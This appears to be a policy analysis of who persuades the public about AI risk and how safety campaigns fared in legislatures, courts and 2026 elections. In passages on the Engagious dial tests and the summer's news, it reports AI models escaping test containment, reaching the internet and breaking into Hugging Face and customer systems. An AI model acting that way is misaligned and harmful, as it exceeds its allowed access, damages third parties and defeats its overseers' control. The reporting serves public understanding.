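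Most people can't check whether AI might escape human control, so they have to decide how much to trust whoever tells them that it might. They may ask whether the speaker knows the subject and is being honest about it, a combination researchers call source credibility. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles on four topics, including whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. They told some readers that an article came from a trustworthy source and others that it came from an untrustworthy one. The trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but a month later that advantage had largely disappeared.

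Shared identity is another reason to believe someone. A listener may assume that a speaker from her own church, party or trade wants much the same things she does and has little reason to mislead her.

People also give extra weight to testimony that goes against the speaker's interest. When a salesman praises a car, the customer can't tell whether he does so because it's good or because he wants the commission, but if he tells her not to buy it, the commission can't be his reason.

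Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, found a limit to this effect. They showed 66 students the opening of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. On a scale from −3 to +3, readers rated the writer's trustworthiness at 0.83 when he recommended himself and at 1.86 when he recommended a rival. But he gained no trust by arguing against a group he belonged to, scoring 0.87 compared with 1.36 when he favoured it, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers may have found him unselfish but also disloyal. In a second experiment, with 288 students, arguing against one's group made readers examine the arguments more closely. In earlier research, when writers gave up something of their own, readers trusted them and examined their arguments less closely.

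A former employee who gave up shares to speak out most closely resembles the writer who recommended a rival. Company heads know at least as much about unreleased models as former employees do, but listeners can disagree about whether a warning goes against their interests. A listener who expects the warning to bring stricter laws may see it as a sacrifice, while one who agrees with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that fear creates demand will see it as a sales pitch. The accusation that warnings are marketing can therefore make executives less credible messengers even if it is false.

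Independent scientists have expertise and no product to sell. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 Americans in May 2026, 54% trusted them a lot or somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. However, the 18% of people who used AI several times a day preferred a company head's judgement on regulation to their member of Congress's, by 44% to 34%. These questions measured whom people trust to make decisions, not whose warnings they believe.

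Bereaved parents can describe something that has already happened, so listeners can't dismiss it as speculation. Their experience makes them authorities on what a chatbot did to one family, but not on whether anyone can control superintelligence. Clergy have no technical expertise either, but they can speak about right and wrong to people who share their faith. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans wanted policy debates to focus slightly more on science (57%) than on the public's values (42%), so there is still a large role for speakers who are not scientists.

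Politicians depend most on shared identity. A Republican who criticises AI companies while Trump calls fear of AI a hoax is arguing against his own side. The students in the scholarship experiments belonged to neither group in the essay, so they most resemble voters with no party. If these voters react as the students did, they will be surprised and listen carefully but won't trust the Republican any more than before, so he will need good arguments.

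### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious came close to testing executives as messengers in 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

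Engagious wanted to start with problems that people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. It tested six policies:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
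- more say for citizens over data centres

In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

The passage on catastrophic risks did worse. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. This is compatible with the September poll that found 60% of voters believed AI executives about the dangers, because the other 40% could have included many conservatives.

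For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) had disclosed on 21 July, a week before the first round. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models had escaped the environment meant to contain them, reached the public internet and broken into Hugging Face. They had also entered customers' systems on other services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team. By the end of July, OpenAI had found more victims than it first reported.

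Most participants had not heard about the attack, and many were horrified. They compared it to *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

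Engagious concluded that a campaign needs a real example to make catastrophe plausible. That may be right, but the tests can't show what effect the executives had, because the second script both removed them and added the attack. Suppose conservatives rated the passage 40 out of 100 in July and 60 in August. If they would have rated a script with neither the executives nor the attack at 40, the executives made no difference and the attack added 20 points. If they would have rated that script at 60, the executives had lowered the rating by 20 points and the attack added nothing. Engagious would have needed to test two more scripts, one with both and one with neither, to separate the two effects.

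Other wording changed as well. The first script claimed that AI makes people dumber, which participants who used AI did not believe about themselves. The second called AI dehumanising, which scored much better. It also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more willing to listen. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gave no scores or numbers of participants, so nobody can calculate how much of the improvement might be chance. Engagious also tested the three executives together, so conservatives may have objected to one of them, to all three, or to any argument that rests on authority.

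OpenAI itself reported the attack, and it gave evidence against itself by admitting that it had lost control of its own models. Listeners might have doubted the same story if it had come only from a safety group.

People can also draw different lessons from the same event. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who said the attack proved that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access to AI for defenders everywhere. Someone who heard about the attack from him might end up wanting fewer restrictions on AI.

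### A scientist or a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a controlled comparison, which the dial tests lacked. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups of about 430. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each pair, one group's text credited the information to a scientist or scientific study, and the other's to a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

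Participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows how far each text moved the average answer compared with the group that read nothing.

| Text and question | Credited to science | Credited to news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text: AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text: AI is good for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Positive text: AI companies need stricter environmental rules | −2.5 | −6.0 |
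| Negative text: AI companies need stricter environmental rules | +7.6 | +3.3 |

The content of the text changed beliefs about the environment by 20 to 30 points, while the source changed them by two points at most. The source had this small effect even though participants trusted scientists more than the news media. Before reading anything, the fifth group rated its trust in information from scientists at about 74 out of 100 and from the news media at about 47.

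In the last row, the negative text raised support for regulation more than twice as much when it came from a scientist as when it came from a journalist, but the gap of 4.3 points is well within the range of chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true gap anywhere between two points in the journalist's favour and eleven in the scientist's. Brodeur and colleagues found a clear effect of the messenger on only one of 14 outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, which is about what chance would produce with that many outcomes.

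Participants in this experiment knew the messenger only from a few words in a paragraph, and the journalist was passing on scientists' findings. They didn't see the speaker's face or learn that the speaker had given anything up. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that adding "scientists say" to a leaflet will do much, but less reason to doubt that a well-known pastor could persuade her own congregation.

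Research on other subjects, including Dür's experiments on interest groups, has also found that the source of a message has small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential election on 34,000 people. The advertisements had small effects whether a candidate or an outside group was behind them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read arguments for various policies, and the arguments were about equally persuasive whether the label named a human or an AI as the author.

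In January 2026, Toscano and Stone showed American voters statements by five public figures without naming them (*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Pope Leo's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment" won the most agreement, at 60%. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" came second, at 44%. Altman's statement about scientific progress got 38%, David Sacks's about cutting red tape got 35%, and Marc Andreessen's about a moral obligation to develop AI got 32%. Voters didn't see the names, so the Pope's lead reflects his words rather than his authority. His statement was harder to disagree with than the others, since few people oppose moral discernment.

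### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

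Coxon had many qualities that should make a messenger credible. He knew the technology, and he told Curi that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He had worked there for only four months, so he gave up less than a long-serving employee might have. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which will look like a second sacrifice to people who think warnings lead to regulation and frighten investors, and like a motive for warning the public to people who think warnings raise the value of AI companies.

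His criticism was more limited than the most quoted lines suggest. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He told Curi that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that it would. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reported that he thought a temporary ban on improving AI models might eventually be necessary.

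Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within about two days, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with two earlier resignations whose warnings had spread much less. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days.

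Leike was better known than Coxon and also had inside knowledge, yet Coxon's post got about 25 times as many views. Insider credibility can't explain the difference, because all three men had it. More likely explanations are luck or something that had changed by September.

One difference was that colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Cal Newport, a critic of such claims, found these replies more shocking than the resignation (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Readers who saw the replies heard from several messengers, and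 the replies may have convinced them more than the original post did.

The public had also heard alarming news about AI that summer. PBS noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real computer systems. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had issued their own warnings a few days before Coxon's post. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the same week, the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety.

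Many people had their own reasons to be angry with the industry by then. Lichtenberg pointed out that data centres were hardly a political issue when Leike resigned, and that most Americans came to oppose them only in February and March 2026. By September, 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices.

Lichtenberg also considered a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible to others. This can happen with true or false claims, and it can start with something as trivial as a social network's algorithm favouring one post. If there was a cascade, the number of views is little evidence that Coxon was right or that his background persuaded anyone.

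Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Nate Soares, who had struggled to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came by, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" The blogger thezvi, who reprinted that account, also described a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, where senators already knew many details of the attack on Hugging Face and Hawley displayed a slide about it. They might well have held the hearing even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

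The week's jump in AI's salience is ambiguous in the same way. Nobody appears to have compared people who read Coxon's post with similar people who didn't, and a view count can't show whether a reader believed the post or only scrolled past it. Fortune's reporter, much like the nuclear disarmament activists Benford studied, complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

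Employees who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. Thezvi noted that most of the speakers in Palisade Research's published interviews with AI lab staff about extinction risk were former employees, and attributed this to a workplace culture that discourages current employees from talking. If that is right, the public mostly hears from insiders who were worried enough to leave, and rarely from those who are calm or who are worried but stay.

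### The experiment that is missing

A proper test would give everyone the same warning and change only the person who delivers it. It would need far more people than a focus group. Suppose that half of an audience supports a law after hearing from an executive, and researchers want to know whether a scientist would add three percentage points. The number of people they need for each messenger is

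n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who support the law after hearing each messenger. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With shares of 0.50 and 0.53, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,350. Allowing for a few unusable answers, researchers would need about 4,400 people per messenger, or 8,800 in total.

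Brodeur and colleagues planned for at least 394 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about ten points when support is near 50%. Detecting a difference less than a third that size takes about eleven times as many people, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision.

Engagious's most interesting result, that executives convinced liberals but not conservatives, would be even harder to confirm. Researchers would have to measure the gap between two messengers among liberals and among conservatives, then compare the two gaps. They would need about 17,400 people per messenger to reliably detect a three-point difference between the gaps, even with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives.

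Such experiments are affordable. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant $0.75, so paying 8,800 people would cost $6,600 before the recruitment website's fees, far less than the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on digital creators each month. Asking for people's opinions both before and after the message could also save money. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, researchers would need only about half as many participants. But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it.

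Designing an experiment that tests the messenger would be harder than doing the arithmetic. A pastor may sound odd reading out an engineer's warning. Comparing one pastor with one engineer could also measure only which of them is the better speaker, so researchers would need several of each. A simpler start would be to repeat Toscano and Stone's survey with the same five statements and print the names for half of the participants.

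Researchers could test how much a sacrifice helps a speaker by showing everyone the same video of a former employee and telling only half of the viewers that he gave up his shares. They should also question people again after a month, as Hovland and Weiss did, because legislators usually vote on a bill some time after the public hears about it.

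## What happened in legislatures, courts and elections

Safety campaigns and the AI industry each won and lost contests in legislatures, courts and elections between 2024 and 2026, and each side cites the results as proof that its approach works. In most of these contests, other things changed besides how the cause was presented.

| Measure | Who led | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
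| California's SB 1047 | State Senator Scott Wiener | Make developers of the largest models take care to prevent catastrophes, and let the state sue if they didn't | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Wiener again | Make large developers publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes | Require safety plans and incident reports; at first, also forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December 2025 |
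| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Senator Ted Cruz in favour, Senator Marsha Blackburn against | Stop states from enforcing their AI laws for up to ten years | The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1 |

### Two bills by the same senator

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose it and help its author promote it. SB 1047 had three: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and regular outside audits. The bill aimed to prevent catastrophes including mass deaths and cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage.

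Supporters asked legislators to prevent disasters that had never happened, and the best known were scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The actors' union joined them late in the campaign. Opponents said the bill would hurt start-ups and discourage developers from publishing their models. This argument presented the bill's costs as widespread, as Wilson's scheme would predict. Several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, whose San Francisco seat Wiener won two years later.

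In August 2024 Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and some criminal penalties from the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then gave it tentative support. Both houses passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it because he thought it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it could miss a small model that was just as dangerous as a large one.

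Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference that he wanted to distinguish "demonstrable" risks from "hypothetical" ones. The same day, he signed two bills from the actors' union that required consent for digital copies of performers. The union thus won protections for its own members shortly before a public-interest bill failed. But the actors' bills cost the industry much less, and studios had already accepted similar terms in the contract that ended the 2023 actors' strike.

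Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

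These two bills are the closest thing in the legislative record to a controlled comparison, because they had the same author, the same governor and most of the same sponsors, and addressed the same danger. Supporters of SB 53 talked about transparency instead of holding companies accountable for disasters. But the bill mainly required reports, so they could hardly have described it any other way, and we can't separate the effect of the new language from that of the lighter demands. The lighter demands are the more likely reason Newsom signed it. After the veto, he had also appointed a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow their recommendations, which made it harder for Newsom to reject.

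### A weaker law in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As in California, its sponsors presented it as protection against disasters, which they defined as events causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The original text forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

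Hochul negotiated for months and signed the bill only after its sponsors agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee the developers.

The bill's sponsors kept their framing but gave up much of the bill, which suggests that the framing alone was not enough to persuade the governor. By then the largest developers also had to comply with California's law, so a similar New York law would cost them little more. In both states, campaigners who warned of catastrophe eventually won a requirement that developers write reports. People who believe the warnings may be disappointed, but the reports could help legislators decide whether to go further.

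### Ninety-nine votes

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Its supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China.

Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, led the successful effort to remove the moratorium. Blackburn talked mainly about children and about musicians, whose voices Tennessee had recently protected from AI imitation. Seventeen Republican governors objected that the federal government was taking power from the states. Attorneys general from both parties, child-safety groups, unions and AI safety groups also campaigned against the moratorium. They wanted different state laws, but all needed states to remain free to pass them. The case fits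 Junk's finding that diverse coalitions do better when an issue is prominent.

The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Two days before the vote, Blackburn accepted a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on children and performers. She withdrew from it when child-safety advocates and others said the exemptions were too weak. Once the compromise collapsed, senators who favoured a moratorium gained nothing by voting for a losing provision during an all-night session. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The result shows that the moratorium lacked a majority, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

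The coalition was also defending existing powers, which is easier than passing a new law. By Quartz's count, the ban failed twice in five months, in a year when large technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months. The broad coalition that stopped the ban could not keep President Trump from then pursuing the same goal through an executive order. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* pointed out that he did so even though Congress had almost unanimously opposed the earlier attempt.

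### Suing under consumer-protection law

Campaigners who can't get a new law passed can ask a court to apply existing law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the suit was modeled on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta over children on social media. The attorneys general treat a chatbot as a product sold to families, so they don't need a judge to accept any theory about superintelligence. Unlike advocacy groups, they also have an official duty to represent the public.

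On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

If the companies' lawyers argue that the warnings were exaggerated, they support Jensen Huang's theory that fear is a sales pitch. If they stand by the warnings, the plaintiffs can use them as evidence. But showing that a business is dangerous doesn't by itself show that it is unfair, and a judge may well think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry.

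The nonprofits face another difficulty that the attorneys general don't. Under California's unfair-competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by showing that it had to divert its own resources to fight the practice. Groups that want to speak for humanity may therefore first have to prove that they suffered a loss themselves. Both suits are too recent to have produced a judgment.

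### The New York primary

Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, planned to influence elections without talking about AI. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that backed winners in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC* (2026) describes the approach as discussing whatever voters already care about, such as the economy and immigration.

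Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group's advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a software company that serves the federal immigration agency. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency, and that one of the company's founders had donated to Leading the Future. He also thought the group had helped him by publicly admitting that it feared his views on AI.

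Public First, the rival network that wants stricter rules, spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and other pro-safety groups brought the total to $19 million. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Sledge found that the two main networks together spent $50.7 million on all the year's primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42%, on this race.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who supported AI regulation. Lasher won 39% of the vote and told OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the spending, that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He presented both companies as narrow interests, even though Anthropic's side shared many of his goals.

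This was a doubtful victory for the industry. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. According to a press report that Encode AI reprinted, he also supported a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to back Bores.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin was an ally of Bores, and the $19 million spent in support of Bores could also explain the rise. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so neither side can show that its money decided the race.

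Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to fear writing AI laws without the industry's help, and Public First wanted them to expect its support if they did. Votes in one district can't measure that effect, and the bills that legislators later drop or introduce would be better evidence.

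Elsewhere, both networks did well in the primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed nationwide had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. Public First's candidates had won everywhere except in Bores's district. In Illinois, however, AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent nearly $20 million in March and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*).

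### Three presentations in November

By 6 November 2026, safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million on the year's congressional elections and the industry's side had spent $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures from federal records. NDTV Profit gave higher totals for the two main networks, probably because it included other spending, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cited another tracker that put the total for 68 House and Senate seats at $79 million.

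The money supported three ways of presenting the issue. Public First treated AI safety as a cause for both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, lead the group, which supported candidates from both parties. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won, including two authors of state AI laws, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's. Bores did not win a seat in Congress that year.

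Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together focused their campaigns on the AI industry's money. Gage summarises their view as being that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. They wanted to make AI money "politically toxic" and to make Democrats the party that stands up to it. They presented their cause as a public concern mainly by accusing the other side of serving a narrow interest, an argument that does not depend on agreement about extinction. Both groups were much smaller than Public First. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million of spending. All ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost.

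Leading the Future campaigned on subjects other than AI. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races undecided. But most were in safe seats, and its candidates lost all three races that Gage counted as competitive. Its largest expenditure was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

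Avoiding the subject of AI in advertisements worked less well than avoiding cryptocurrency had. One plausible reason is that few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency in 2024, while many disliked AI by 2026. Opponents can also tell voters about the AI money even when the advertisements don't mention it.

Another drawback of the tactic was that a candidate who wins after advertisements about immigration has no reason to think that voters want lightly regulated AI. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds become governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. The group also spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, contributions may buy access to lawmakers that helps when a bill is being negotiated, which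 election results can't show.

### Why the results don't rank the strategies

Democrats won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional victory in half a century, according to The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* The table shows results for the general-election candidates whom Gage names, by party and backer. It leaves out Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats, whom she does not name.

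| Backer | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the money did. The clearest example is Florida's 25th district, where Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, won. Someone who looked only at this race might conclude that voters prefer light regulation, but South Carolina alone might suggest the opposite.

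The populist groups' perfect record is also less surprising than it looks. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans. If each of the nine had an 85% chance of losing in such a year whatever the groups did, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time (0.85⁹). The real chance would probably be higher, because results in a national wave tend to move together. Democrats also flipped many House seats where neither group had campaigned.

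The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat from Los Angeles, so a Democratic wave can't explain why he lost. Campaigning against AI money might have made the difference. But he had nearly lost in 2022, before any AI super PAC existed, so he may simply have been vulnerable.

The groups also chose where to spend, which affects their success rates. A network that backs 48 candidates who would each have an 85% chance of winning without it should expect about 41 winners even if its advertisements persuade nobody. A network that backs 17 candidates with even chances should expect eight or nine, so ten winners might reflect effective advertising or a little luck. Leading the Future, with a success rate of 85%, could therefore have had less effect than Public First, with 59%. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races,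 so there is little spending in those races to compare.

Some contests also count twice, because Guardrails Alliance deliberately attacked candidates whom Leading the Future supported, including Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Their losses counted as two successes for Guardrails Alliance and two failures for Leading the Future, though there were only two races.

### Candidates who campaigned on technology

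Many Democrats took up the issue themselves. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for federal office and state governor. The advertisements cost about $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, it had found two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies. Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026) gave a much larger figure for advertising about data centres. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, argued that so many candidates would not have paid for the message unless tests had shown that it worked.

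Campaigns test their advertisements, so this is some evidence, but consultants also copy one another. Shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centres were performing poorly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) recounts this and adds that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the subject no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats may also have used these advertisements most in difficult races, where they would have done worse with any message.

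Several counts of winners and losers are misleading because they leave out a comparison. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, lists at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium on data centres. Without the number of such candidates who lost, readers can't tell whether the position helped. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters". That would be unremarkable if most Republicans were boosters, and the same article found Republicans much friendlier to data centres than Democrats on average.

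A single district can be misleading for the same reason. In southern New Jersey, the Republican Jeff Van Drew lost by three points after winning by 17 in 2024. He had supported a data centre that local people fiercely opposed, and The New Republic reported that the issue featured in his opponent's campaign. To find out how much the data centre contributed to this 20-point swing, one would have to compare the district with similar ones that had no data centre.

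### Data centres on the ballot

Local ballot measures avoid some of these problems because voters decide one question without choosing a party. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 contests on election day. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a rule, much weaker than a ban, that would have required public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

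Later counts differ slightly. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), citing a consulting firm's research, reported 44 restrictions approved and one defeated. The margins were wide in every count. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reported that in Ohio, which had about half the measures, Trenton banned large data centres with 80% of the vote and Perry approved restrictions with 87%.

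The local votes were the AI industry's clearest defeat in 2026, but they covered only a small part of the country. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes across the measures, about as many as one House race usually draws. The places were also not typical. Residents had often organised because a developer wanted to build nearby, and in Ohio a statewide coalition helped more than a dozen communities write their measures. Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. That is stronger evidence of agreement across parties than the congressional results provide.

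The voters were mostly not thinking about losing control of AI. WVXU's reporter heard about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or its industry, according to Talking Points Memo (2026).

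The most successful campaign against the industry asked people to protect their own neighbourhoods. That is strictly a sectional interest, because a ban in Trenton may send the data centre to another town. The campaigners gave it a wider meaning by describing it as ordinary people beating "big tech". AI safety groups can use the same language, but the measures do little about severe risks. WVXU expected projects that already had permits to go ahead, and a developer can train the same model elsewhere.

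The industry did react to the votes. Two days after the election, OpenAI asked for laws on responsible investment in AI infrastructure and promised to pay the full cost of the electricity its data centres use. Companies can satisfy a complaint about electricity bills much more easily than one about superintelligence, so the promise could weaken one of the safety movement's most popular allies.

### What voters told the exit polls

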